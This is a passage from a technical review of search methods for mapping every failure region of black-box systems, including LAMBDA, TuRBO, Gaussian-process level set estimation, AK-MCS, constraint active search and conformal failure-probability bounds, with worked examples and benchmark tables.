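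The function suits LAMBDA's starting procedure. Each corner cell fills 1.7% of the square, so about four of the 256 evenly spread starting points fall in each. LAMBDA has therefore almost certainly sampled the slopes of all four tall peaks before it makes its first choice.

#### The Ripples function

Wu and colleagues could find few functions with many parameters and several equally high peaks, so they designed one. For five parameters, each between −5 and 5, it is

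f(x) = Σᵢ [ exp(−rᵢ²/2) + 0.1 cos(2√2 rᵢ) − 0.1 ],

where rᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th of five centres. Each centre has one coordinate at −3 and the others at 0. The exponential makes a tall peak at each centre and the cosine adds the low ripples that give the function its name. The threshold is 0.7.

The paper gives the height of the peaks as 1, but the printed formula makes them lower. At one centre, the other four centres are each 3√2 away, so each of their cosines is cos(12) = 0.84 instead of 1. Each of these four terms lowers the score by about 0.015, leaving 0.94. The true maxima lie slightly to one side and reach about 0.97. The printed formula may be missing a factor of π inside the cosine, which would restore the height to 1. The comparison between methods is still fair if they all ran on the same function, but anyone repeating the experiment should check which version they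 have.

LAMBDA, with TuRBO as its local optimiser, averaged 0.98. TuRBO alone averaged 0.89 and scored 0.45 in its worst run. LaMCTS averaged about 0.4 and never passed 0.8. In its best run, it found dangerous inputs around other peaks early on but ended up sampling only one peak. Random search, the genetic algorithm and differential evolution found no regions.

These scores are easier to interpret when compared with the F2 score of a map that shows some of the five regions perfectly and omits the rest.

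| Regions mapped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1 |

TuRBO's worst run thus corresponds to two regions out of five, and the plot of that run shows its samples crowded around two peaks. Wu and colleagues conclude from LAMBDA's average of 0.98 that it covered all five regions in every run. The average alone cannot establish this, since nine perfect runs and one that missed a region would also average 0.98. Their plot of LAMBDA's worst run is better evidence, because it shows that the search missed one region for the first 35,000 evaluations but then found it.

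That delay may come from the initial sample. A Ripples peak stands out clearly only within a distance of about 2, and a ball of that radius fills 0.17% of the five-dimensional box. On average, fewer than two of the 1,024 initial points fall in each ball. If the points were random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the five balls contained none.

#### The driving test

In the car-following simulation, LAMBDA reached an average F2 score of 0.94 after 3,000 runs and 0.96 after 5,000. Its map showed the same three main critical areas as the full grid.

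This result provides little evidence of an advantage for LAMBDA, because the Sobol sequence and random search also passed 0.9 within the same budget. Wu and colleagues say the experiment only demonstrates how LAMBDA could be used in practice.

### Why TuRBO is fast but unreliable

TuRBO is the strongest competitor in these experiments, and its best run on Ripples covered all five regions sooner than LAMBDA's best. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) designed it for functions with many parameters, where a single statistical model of the whole space tends to be poor. TuRBO instead runs several local searches, each with its own model and its own *trust region*, a box centred on the best input that search has found.

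A trust region doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. If it becomes too small, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one. TuRBO chooses the next input by Thompson sampling across all the trust regions, so the most promising ones get the most evaluations.

Each local search climbs quickly, but two of them can climb the same peak. On Ripples, which has five peaks, TuRBO used five trust regions. If each one is equally likely to end at any peak, the chance that the first five all end at different peaks is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%. With restarts, it would take 11.4 local searches on average to reach all five. The number needed varies widely between runs, which fits the wide spread in TuRBO's scores.

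*Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticises the same feature from an optimisation perspective, noting that the local models share no information and that a restart permanently loses the earlier observations. A tester can still use those observations to draw the final map, but TuRBO does not use them to avoid a peak it has already climbed.

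LAMBDA's density term supplies this missing memory by lowering the score of any part that already has many samples, whichever local search produced them. The Ripples experiment is good evidence that this makes the results more reliable, but ten runs are too few to show how reliable. Even if all ten covered every region, the true share of runs that miss a region could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

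### What the comparison leaves open

LAMBDA differs from LaMCTS in its weights, exploration term, flattened tree and the form of its boundaries. Wu and colleagues use pictures to illustrate the effects of the weights and the new score, but they don't report F2 scores for each change on its own. The large gap between LAMBDA and LaMCTS shows that the changes improve performance when combined, but not which of them matter.

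The competing methods were also not designed for coverage. Wang and colleagues and Eriksson and colleagues both designed their methods to find one best input, which is roughly what the methods did. A fairer test would include methods that also look for every input on one side of a threshold.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) had already published one in *Part-X*. They make the same objection to LaMCTS, saying it focuses on "the elite region" of the input space, while their users want to know about every failure, however mild. Part-X divides the space into boxes and fits a separate statistical model in each. It labels a box as violating if the model predicts with high confidence that every input in it fails, and as satisfying if the model predicts with high confidence that every input is safe. It splits undecided boxes into smaller ones, down to a minimum size. It also keeps testing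 the labelled boxes a little, mostly those with the highest predicted chance of failure, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

Unlike LAMBDA, Part-X uses the threshold during the search to label boxes, and it uses the labels to decide which boxes to split. But within an undecided box, it takes a few initial samples and then looks for the worst input, as an optimiser would. Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits on the volume of wrongly labelled space, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the tester knows the correct settings of the statistical models in advance. Wu and colleagues did not include Part-X in their comparison.

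Wu and colleagues prove no guarantee for LAMBDA. *chisao* (2026), an optimiser for functions with many peaks, gives an idea of what a simple one looks like. It starts hill climbs from N random inputs and finds all K peaks with a probability of at least 1 − α if

N ≥ ln(K/α) / ρ_min,

where ρ_min is the share of the space from which a climb leads to the peak that is hardest to reach. For the four corner peaks of the Hölder table function, a probability of 99% takes 355 starting points. A tester with a real black box does not know K or ρ_min, so the formula is of limited practical use. But it does state what one would have to assume, and LAMBDA has no equivalent statement.

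### A successor with a boundary bonus

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach in a method called ITEM, which keeps the density weights and corrects some of the earlier weaknesses. ITEM rescales the terms of the score to similar sizes, because a large average can otherwise trap the search in one place. It also gives a bonus to parts that contain both dangerous and safe samples, and the bonus is larger if the samples on either side are still far from the threshold. Early in the search, ITEM switches this bonus off at random to avoid using the whole budget on the first boundary it finds.

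The researchers tested ITEM on two functions of their own and on a driving simulation in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car. These are the F2 scores.

| Test | Evaluations | ITEM | ITEM without the boundary bonus | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with 2 parameters | 900 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.829 |
| Cut-in simulation, 3 parameters | 2,750 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.855 |
| Function with 4 parameters | 30,000 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.029 |

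The four-parameter result supports the density-based search. Only 0.004% of that space is dangerous, so about one in 30,000 random points would land in a dangerous region. The boundary bonus made almost no difference to F2, but it improved a different output, the rectangular boxes drawn around the dangerous regions, which matched the true regions better in all three tests. Without the bonus, the search kept sampling the centre of each region in the two-parameter test, as expected when the score ignores the threshold.

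The cut-in simulation is a weak test of coverage because ITEM found only one dangerous region in it. The researchers compared the two most distant dangerous runs in that region and found that late braking caused the danger in both. They conclude that engineers need to analyse only one run per region. Two runs are little evidence for such a general rule, and the rule fails whenever two failure modes overlap in one region.

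*DiCriTest* (2025), from a different group, uses a similar idea: it moves tests away from well-explored parts of the space and towards high-risk parts that are less explored. In three simulated environments, it produced critical scenarios between 37% and 172% more often than random testing, although random testing gave more diverse results. This supports the general approach, but no group outside the one that developed LAMBDA appears to have published a test of LAMBDA itself.

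Such a test should include regions of unequal size. In the Hölder table function at a threshold of 18, in Ripples and in both ITEM functions, all the dangerous regions are equally large and equally high, which suits a method that compares average scores. Wu and colleagues published their code with the Hölder table function as an example, so an easy first check would be to lower the threshold to 15 and see how many of the four thin strips LAMBDA finds.

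## Searching with a statistical model of the function

LAMBDA does not use the threshold δ while it searches. Other methods fit a surrogate, a fast-to-evaluate statistical model of f, to the evaluations made so far. The surrogate predicts the score of every untested input with a margin of error, so a search can compare each prediction with δ before evaluating f there. The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which engineers also call Kriging.

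### How a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process treats the scores at different inputs as normal random variables that are correlated with one another. Before any evaluation, every input has the same predicted score m and the same standard deviation s. A *kernel* k(x, x′) specifies how closely the scores at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

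where ℓ is the *length scale*, roughly the distance over which one score says anything about another. After n evaluations with scores y, the prediction μ(x) and the uncertainty σ(x) are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

K is the n × n table of kernel values between the evaluated inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them. If the scores are noisy, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The uncertainty depends on where the tester has evaluated f but not on the scores, so a surprising score doesn't widen the margins of error unless the tester refits s and ℓ.

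A function of one input, which Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, use as an illustration, makes a convenient example:

f(x) = 5 exp(−(x + 5)²) + 5 exp(−(x − 5)²) − 2 exp(−x²) − 1.

The function has peaks of height 4 at x = −5 and x = 5. With the threshold set at 3, each peak gives a dangerous region 0.94 wide. Suppose x runs from −10 to 10, m = 0, s = 2 and ℓ = 1, and the tester has evaluated the function at x = −5 (score 4) and x = −4 (score 0.84).

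At −4.5, halfway between the two recorded points, the score has a correlation of 0.8825 with each recorded score, and the recorded scores have a correlation of 0.6065 with each other. Each recorded score therefore gets a weight of 0.8825/(1 + 0.6065) = 0.5493, and the model predicts 0.5493 × (4 + 0.84) = 2.66. The two scores account for 2 × 0.8825 × 0.5493 = 0.9695 of the variance at −4.5, which leaves σ = 2 × √(1 − 0.9695) = 0.35. At x = 5, the correlations with the recorded scores are practically zero, so the model predicts 0 with σ = 2.

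| Input x | −6 | −5.5 | −4.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction μ | 3.01 | 4.06 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Uncertainty σ | 1.48 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 2 |
| True score | 0.84 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 4 |

### Looking for a higher score or a doubtful one

An optimiser and a coverage search can use this same model and still choose different inputs. *Expected improvement*, a standard acquisition function for optimisation, is the average amount by which a new score would exceed the best score so far, y*, counting a lower score as zero:

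EI(x) = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. With y* = 4, the values are 0.34 at −5.5, 0.22 at −6 and 0.02 at 5, so the optimiser tests −5.5, close to the peak it has already found.

*Level set estimation* is the task of deciding for every input which side of the threshold it is on. Its oldest rule of this kind, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the *straddle* rule:

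straddle(x) = κσ(x) − |μ(x) − δ|.

The constant κ is usually 1.96, which makes μ ± κσ a 95% interval. The value is positive only if that interval straddles δ. In the example, the value is 2.89 at −6, 0.92 at 5, 0.46 at −5.5 and 0.34 at −4.5. The search tests −6, where the predicted score is almost exactly at the threshold but very uncertain.

The behaviour of the rule depends heavily on κ. Inatsu and colleagues ran it for 20 evaluations on the two-peak function, starting from −5. With κ = 1 it tested only inputs with predictions close to the threshold, and with κ = 10 it spaced its tests almost evenly. Their *randomised straddle* draws a new κ² at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The average κ is 1.25, and κ exceeds a number c with probability exp(−c²/2), so about 15% of κ values exceed 1.96.

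Inatsu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of this method shrinks to zero as evaluations accumulate, if f is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. The loss is the distance between each misclassified input's score and the threshold, averaged over the whole space. This is a weak guarantee for coverage, because missing an entire region adds little to the loss if the region is small and its scores are only just above the threshold. On the Hölder table function with a threshold of 18, for example, missing one corner region adds only about 0.0006.

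The randomised rule did as well as or better than competing methods in tests on functions with two inputs and on measurements from a silicon ingot. But random sampling had the best F-score for the first 250 to 300 of 500 evaluations on two of three functions with five inputs. Inatsu and colleagues also say that randomising κ does not improve practical performance dramatically over a fixed value; its main advantage is that users do not have to choose κ.

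### Classifying inputs by confidence intervals

The straddle rule came with no guarantee. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) introduced LSE, an algorithm that has one, and used it to map algae in a lake. LSE works on a finite list of candidate inputs.

1. Compute the interval μ ± κσ for every unclassified candidate, and keep only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals.
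2. Classify a candidate as above the threshold if the lower end of its interval is greater than δ − ε, and as below if the upper end is at most δ + ε. The tolerance ε spares the search from settling very close calls.
3. Evaluate the unclassified candidate with the greatest *ambiguity*, which is the smaller of two distances: from δ up to the top of the interval, and from δ down to the bottom.
4. Repeat until every candidate has a class.

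Without the overlapping in step 1, the ambiguity is the straddle value. The difference lies mostly in κ. For a failure chance of 5%, Gotovos and colleagues set

κ² = 2 ln(|D| π² t² / 0.3),

where |D| is the number of candidates and t the number of the current step. With 1,000 candidates, κ starts at 4.6 and passes 6 by the hundredth step. They prove that with a probability of at least 95%, every classification is then correct to within ε. The number of evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε² for the kernel above, with logarithmic factors that get worse as inputs are added.

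Inatsu and colleagues object that such a large κ is too conservative and performs poorly in practice. For coverage, some caution is useful because a wide interval keeps an unexplored candidate on the undecided list. But the guarantee again assumes that f is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows.

A related method, *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016), treats optimisation and level set estimation together. It chooses evaluations that shrink the total variance over the candidates still in doubt, and allows some evaluations to require more resources than others.

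### The U function and the expected feasibility function

Structural engineers developed similar rules for estimating failure probabilities. *Overview of structural reliability analysis methods part III global reliability methods* names two typical and mature methods, AK-MCS and EGRA. AK-MCS stands for active Kriging with Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a large sample of inputs from the density p(x), fits a Gaussian process to a few of them, and then evaluates the sampled input with the smallest value of

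U(x) = |μ(x) − δ| / σ(x).

*Principle of AK methods* credits this rule to Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011). The probability that the model has put x on the wrong side of the threshold is Φ(−U), so the rule tests the input whose classification is least certain.

U measures only the doubt about the class and ignores how much the model could learn. An input with μ = 2.999 and σ = 0.001 has a U of 1, and so looks more urgent than an unexplored input with μ = 0 and σ = 2, which has a U of 1.5. If the search can test any input in a continuous space, it can always find one where μ equals δ exactly and U is zero. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, warn that a search can get stuck at such inputs. They maximise

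σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − δ|)

instead, where ε is a small positive number. Once an input is within ε of the threshold, getting closer no longer helps it, and the search moves on when σ there is small enough. In AK-MCS itself the sample is finite, which has a similar effect: the search leaves an edge when no sampled input near it has a smaller U than the unexplored ones.

EGRA, short for efficient global reliability analysis, uses the *expected feasibility function*:

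EFF(x) = the expected value of max(2σ(x) − |f(x) − δ|, 0).

EFF measures how far the true score is likely to fall inside a band that extends 2σ on either side of the threshold. Because the width of the band is proportional to σ, EFF equals σ multiplied by a number that depends only on U, which is 1.22 when U is 0 and 0.64 when U is 1.5. So EFF, unlike U, gives low priority to an input whose predicted score is very close to the threshold but whose σ is small.

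### Enlarging the set above the threshold

Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, choose each test to enlarge the set of inputs they can confidently place above the threshold. An input belongs to this set only if μ − 1.96σ > δ, which means the model gives it at least a 97.5% probability of exceeding the threshold. They calculate the expected size of the set after each candidate test and choose the candidate that gives the largest. This needs no simulation, because the updated σ does not depend on the test's result and the updated μ is linear in it. A small extra term proportional to σ stops the search from staying in one place forever.

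Zanette and colleagues say that their expected-volume rule expands the region it has already identified as far as possible before exploring elsewhere. In one experiment, they simulated twenty vehicles for five seconds to find how precise the vehicles' acceleration and steering manoeuvres had to be to keep hard braking rare. With 20 evaluations, straddle and LSE spread their tests out and classified little with confidence, whereas the expected-volume rule placed its tests close together and confidently identified a sizeable area.

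The 97.5% cut-off suits an engineer who needs some settings that certainly meet a requirement. In a search for danger, "above the threshold" means unsafe, so the same cut-off wrongly leaves out inputs that are probably unsafe. Zanette and colleagues prove that a cut-off of c minimises the expected loss if a false positive has a loss of c and a false negative has a loss of 1 − c. At 97.5%, a false alarm therefore counts 39 times as much as a missed danger. A tester who considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, the same weights as in the F2 score, should mark every input whose probability of being unsafe is above 20%.

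### Constraint active search

All the level set rules above are meant to settle the border. Malkomes and colleagues observe that such rules leave too few samples inside the region, and designed *constraint active search* to fill it. They use the neighbourhood volume within a distance r of the evaluated inputs as the goal of the search itself. The value of testing x is

ECI(x) is the sum of P(f(x′) > δ) over all candidates x′ that lie within r of x but not within r of any evaluated input.

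ECI stands for *expected coverage improvement*. Areas that a test has already covered add nothing to a candidate's ECI, even when their class is uncertain, so the search moves on to uncovered areas. If several candidates tie, the search takes the one furthest from all earlier tests.

In one experiment, each design was a glass surface covered in tiny cones, described by four parameters. The glass had to reflect little light both head-on and at an angle. In another, each design was the shape of a magnetic coil for a fusion device, described by nine parameters and judged by only one score. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

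| Search rule | Glass: satisfactory designs found | Glass: coverage recall | Coil: coverage recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected coverage improvement | 56 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Most probable success (one-step active search) | 157 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 122 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Straddle | 21 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Random search | 22 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

ECI found about a third as many good glass designs as one-step active search and still covered the whole region. It also had by far the smallest fill distance on the glass problem. Straddle was at a disadvantage there, because the researchers adapted it to two scores by switching between them at each step. On the coil it had only one score to follow and still did no better than random search. (The paper prints identical coil results for straddle and one other rule, so one of those rows may be a slip.)

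The fill distance of ECI is also provably at most four times the smallest possible for the same number of tests. The proof assumes that the region is already known, so it covers how evenly ECI fills a region, not whether ECI finds it.

Siam, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search*, search for drug molecules. Very different molecules often have the same properties, so their method measures distance between scores instead of inputs. It favors molecules whose optimistic predicted scores meet every threshold and differ from those already found. They tested it on four proteins, each with a million available compounds and five scores per compound. In 220 evaluations it found more acceptable molecules than four rival methods and spread them more evenly. The straddle rule found the fewest on the SARS-CoV-2 protein. Each result averages only four trials, and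 the lead was statistically clear on just one of the cancer proteins.

This change can make coverage worse. With a single risk score, one dangerous region may contain every score from δ to the maximum, so once a search has filled that region, a second region would add no new scores. The idea is more promising with several scores. In the driving test, separate scores for the danger ahead and the danger behind would distinguish the two kinds of collision, though this brings the method closer to covering failure modes than to covering regions.

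### Bayesian safety validation

A search can alternate between exploration and refinement instead of balancing them in one formula. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that report only pass or fail. It converts the results to a scale that a Gaussian process can model, and converts the model's predictions back into a failure probability h(x). Each round runs three tests.

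1. **Uncertainty exploration** tests the input with the greatest σ(x).
2. **Boundary refinement** tests the input with the greatest h(1 − h) + 0.1σ. The first part peaks where h is 0.5, on the predicted border.
3. **Failure region sampling** draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, with likelier inputs more probable.

The first two steps also multiply by p(x) raised to a power, which favours inputs that are likely in real use. The power shrinks towards zero over the rounds, so later rounds penalise unlikely inputs less.

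An experiment tested combinations of the steps to show what each one contributes. It used two separate square failure regions, one more likely to be encountered in use than the other. Each combination had 90 evaluations, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Steps used | Share of tests that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
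| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone found many failures, but its probability estimate had an error of 94%. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration it exploits a single failure mode. The size of the error suggests that it usually mapped the less likely square and missed the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, close to the 3.6% for all three steps together, and adding boundary refinement to exploration made the estimate worse. Five runs are too few to rank the combinations finely, but they leave little doubt that exploration is the essential step.

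Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Of 999 simulated approaches, 571 failed, and the failures fell in several separate regions. They estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, so sampling 999 approaches from normal operations would have produced about six failures. The work supplements the aircraft's certification in the United States.

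### Which rules leave a known region

On the two-peak function, the tester follows the straddle rule and evaluates −6, which scores 0.84. The region around −5 now has a safe test on either side, and at −4.5 the model predicts 2.99 with an uncertainty of 0.27. The tester has not yet found the second region, around 5. The table compares the rules at this point, giving the value each assigns to a test at each place and then the choice it makes. The last column repeats the comparison with a prior standard deviation s of 0.6 instead of 2. The ambiguity row uses 1,000 candidates, and the coverage row uses r = 0.5.

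| Rule | Known edge, x = −4.5 | Unexplored, x = 5 | Next test, s = 2 | Next test, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.00 | 0.02 | unexplored | known peak |
| Straddle, κ = 1.96 | 0.51 | 0.92 | unexplored | known edge |
| LSE ambiguity | 1.36 | 6.12 | unexplored | known edge |
| U (smallest wins) | 0.05 | 1.50 | known edge | known edge |
| Expected feasibility | 0.33 | 1.28 | unexplored | known edge |
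| Expected volume | about 0.1 | about 0.03 | known edge | known edge |
| Expected coverage improvement | 0 | 0.07 | unexplored | unexplored |

With s = 2, most of the rules select a test outside the region already found. The expected-volume rule stays there for a few more tests, until both edges are settled and further tests nearby would add little. Expected improvement leaves for the wrong reason, because it rewards only scores above 4 and would give no credit for finding a second region with a peak of 3.5. The randomised straddle would test elsewhere in about 23% of its steps.

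With s = 0.6, only expected coverage improvement moves away from the known edges. The threshold is now five standard deviations above the prior mean, so the model predicts that every unexplored input is safe. The straddle value at input 5 is 1.96 × 0.6 − 3 = −1.8, while any input on a known edge has a positive value. The randomised rule gives input 5 a positive value only when κ exceeds 5, which happens about once in 270,000 draws. LSE does worst because it classifies the inputs around 5 as safe at the first step, never revises that classification, and stops once it has classified the inputs around the known edges.

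The assumption of five standard deviations is not extreme, because the Hölder table function's threshold of 18 is also about that far above its mean. Over the square, the function has a mean of about 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 3. A tester can refit s to the data, and one dangerous score will raise it, but many safe scores will lower it again. The rarer dangerous scores are, the lower the probability they get from a model fitted to ordinary scores.

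Refinement can then use up the whole budget, because the border can always be located more precisely. Each test reduces uncertainty only within about one length scale, so the number of tests needed depends on how many patches of that size make up the border. A disc with a radius of two length scales has a border of about 13 patches, while a ball of the same radius in five dimensions has about 420. A search that prioritizes uncertain points on the border must test most of these patches before it looks elsewhere.

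Expected coverage improvement and the exploration step of Bayesian safety validation avoid this problem because they move to new areas whether or not the threshold appears reachable. Far from any known failure, however, both in effect spread tests evenly. They find a new region only when a test lands in or near it, and Bayesian safety validation uses only a third of its tests for exploration.

### Computing cost, many inputs and wrong smoothness

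Solving the equations for μ and σ takes time proportional to n³, so it takes a thousand times as long with ten times as many evaluations. If the tester refits the model after every evaluation, the total time grows as n⁴. Zanette and colleagues save time by storing the uncertainty for a fixed grid and updating it after each test, but the stored table has an entry for every pair of grid points. A 50 × 50 grid has about six million pairs. A grid with 50 points along each of five inputs has over 300 million points, and far more pairs. These methods therefore suit slow simulators and budgets of hundreds or a few thousand runs.

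More inputs also leave the model with less information about most of the space, which lies further than one length scale from any test. This may be why random sampling led for so long on the functions with five inputs. Reliability engineers report better results with many inputs. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) describes a Kriging method as efficient with up to 100 random variables. That method estimates a failure probability, using true evaluations to correct the surrogate's errors, which is a smaller task than finding every region. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* handles several failure regions at once, with probabilities down to about one in a billion, but its purpose is also to estimate the probability.

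A wrong length scale can make the tester miss a region completely. Suppose the tester of the two-peak function assumes ℓ = 5 instead of 1, with s = 2, and has made a single test at x = 2, which scored −1.04. The model then predicts −0.87 at x = 5, with an uncertainty of 1.10. This implies about a 1 in 4,000 chance that the score at x = 5 exceeds the threshold, although the true score there is 4. With ℓ = 1, the same test would have left x = 5 undecided.

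Recent work deals with this in two ways. *AK-MCS-C2* keeps the Gaussian process but adjusts its margins of error using *conformal prediction*, which measures how wrong the model is on evaluations left out of the fit. The adjusted margins guide the search and give upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. This removes the need to trust the assumed normal distribution, but the errors are measured at points the search has already evaluated.

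Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, replace the Gaussian process with a support vector machine fitted only to the labels "above" and "below". They study simulators whose scores jump, where a smooth kernel blurs the jump and misplaces the border. If a score jumps from 2 to 4, a search for inputs that score exactly 3 can't find any. They generate candidates by moving along the estimated border, then test a well-spread selection of them. Spreading the tests reduces wasted effort on a known border, especially when it is strongly curved or the simulator has many inputs. But all the candidates come from the classifier's current border, so a region that no earlier test has touched has to be found by other means.

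## Knowing whether a region has been missed

A tester mapping a new system cannot compute the map's recall, because that requires counting the dangerous inputs the map misses. The tester has only the recorded scores and a surrogate's predictions for the rest of the space.

A surrogate can estimate the recall, but it can assign high confidence to wrong predictions where it has no samples. In the earlier two-peak example, with a threshold of 3 and a prior standard deviation of 0.6, a search might locate both edges of the region around −5 and test nothing near 5. The surrogate would then give each unexplored input a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million of exceeding the threshold, so it would estimate the map's recall at above 99.99%, when the true recall is 50%.

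Methods without a Gaussian process have the same difficulty. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with evaluated inputs at the corners. If all the corners of a triangle are safe, the method counts the whole triangle as safe. The paper warns that a small closed failure region can therefore go unnoticed inside triangles counted as safe.

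### Stopping when the surrogate is confident

*AK-MCS-C²* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) tested four search rules on the modified Rastrigin function, which has many separate failure islands. The four islands nearest the centre are discs with a radius of about 0.07. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the true failure probability is 7.3%. Each search drew 10,000 candidates from that distribution, evaluated 20 of them, then chose further tests from the rest. The table gives medians over 50 repetitions, except in the last column, which gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of its mean.

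| Search rule | Evaluations | Error in failure probability | Variation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U function | 409 | −25.7% | 12.8% |
| Expected feasibility | 564 | +0.7% | 3.2% |
| Conformal, standard | 525 | +0.6% | 12.8% |
| Conformal, cautious | 541 | −0.3% | 10.8% |

The U rule, which tests the input whose class is least certain, stops when the smallest U reaches 2. At that point, the model gives every candidate at most a 2.3% chance of being misclassified. Jaber and colleagues explain that the model's uncertainty fell sharply inside the explored areas, so the search stopped while isolated regions remained undiscovered and "confidently misclassified".

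Judging by the last column, the two conformal rules seem less reliable than expected feasibility, even though their medians look as good. Drawing 10,000 candidates at random would by itself make the estimate vary by about 3.6%, and the expected feasibility results vary no more than that. The conformal results vary about three times as much, so some of those searches probably ended with large errors.

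Expected feasibility isn't always the safer choice either. On an oscillator with six inputs and a connected border, it stopped after 32 evaluations with an estimate 5.5% too high, while the U rule used 118 evaluations and its estimate was within 2%.

### What conformal intervals guarantee

The conformal rules calculate their margins of error in four steps.

1. Leave out one evaluated input i, and predict its score from the others.
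2. Divide the size of the error by the uncertainty that the model gave for that prediction. Call the result Rᵢ.
3. For a new input x, take the prediction μ₋ᵢ(x) and uncertainty σ₋ᵢ(x) of the model without input i, and compute μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢσ₋ᵢ(x) and μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢσ₋ᵢ(x).
4. Repeat for all n evaluated inputs, which gives n lower ends and n upper ends, and trim the extremes.

With 99 evaluations and a trimming level α of 0.1, the interval runs from the tenth smallest lower end to the tenth largest upper end. If the model has often been overconfident, the Rᵢ are large and the interval is wide. Among the candidates whose intervals contain the threshold, the search tests the one with the widest.

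The standard intervals contain the true score with a probability of at least 1 − 2α, here 80%. The cautious version, which uses the most extreme of the left-out predictions, raises this minimum to 90%. Both figures are averages over possible data sets and new inputs, and do not hold for each input separately. Intervals could be right over 90% of the space and wrong over the remaining 10%, which could contain the whole of a dangerous set that fills 0.4% of the space.

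The guarantee also assumes that the evaluated inputs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A search that uses earlier scores to choose its tests breaks this assumption. On the four-branch function, the standard intervals ended up containing only about 74% of the true scores, below even the guaranteed 80%. The cautious intervals stayed close to or above 90% on all the benchmarks.

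Jaber and colleagues set the lower bound on the failure probability at the share of candidates whose whole interval lies on the failing side of the threshold, and the upper bound at the share whose interval lies at least partly on that side. (The printed formulas seem to have the two labels swapped.) The search stops when the bounds differ by at most 0.001. The paper calls these bounds "certified", which is too strong because the intervals can be wrong. Even if 90% of them are right, 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates can have wrong intervals, which is more than the roughly 730 candidates that fail on the Rastrigin function. Checking the intervals requires true scores at untested inputs, so when evaluations are limited, the tester would have to set some aside for this.

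### Sampled and learned failure modes

At every step of an active search, an *inner optimiser* must find the input with the best value of the acquisition function. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, examined whether the choice of inner optimiser affects which failures the search finds.

Yeh gave all the methods the same kind of Gaussian process, the same random sample of inputs, the same first evaluations and the same stopping rule. Five inner optimisers searched the continuous space, with equal budgets for evaluating the acquisition function. Other methods scored every input in the fixed sample, or pool, as AK-MCS does. The problems had between 2 and 100 input variables, and each method ran 20 times on each problem. The comparison between pool and continuous methods is less controlled than the one among continuous methods, because the pool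 methods used U and the continuous methods used rules that also account for how likely an input is.

A hybrid of swarm search and gradient climbing did not do better than its rivals, contrary to the main hypothesis. In 110 comparisons of accuracy, it won 6, tied 64 and lost 40.

A secondary hypothesis concerned systems with four components, where each component that can fail is a separate failure mode. Yeh distinguished two levels of success. A search has *sampled* a mode if it has evaluated at least one input within a distance of 1 of that component's failure border. It has *learned* the mode if its final estimate of the mode's probability is between half and twice the true value. The distinction matters because some sampled modes in pilot runs still had an estimated probability of zero. This can happen when one test near a border leaves the model predicting that everything beyond it is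 safe.

The worst results came from multistart L-BFGS-B, which climbs the slope of the acquisition function from ten starting points. The table shows its results when it chose one test at a time.

| System | Runs that never sampled some mode | Runs that left some mode unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, standard version | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Four-branch, second version | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
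| Four components, 20 inputs | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
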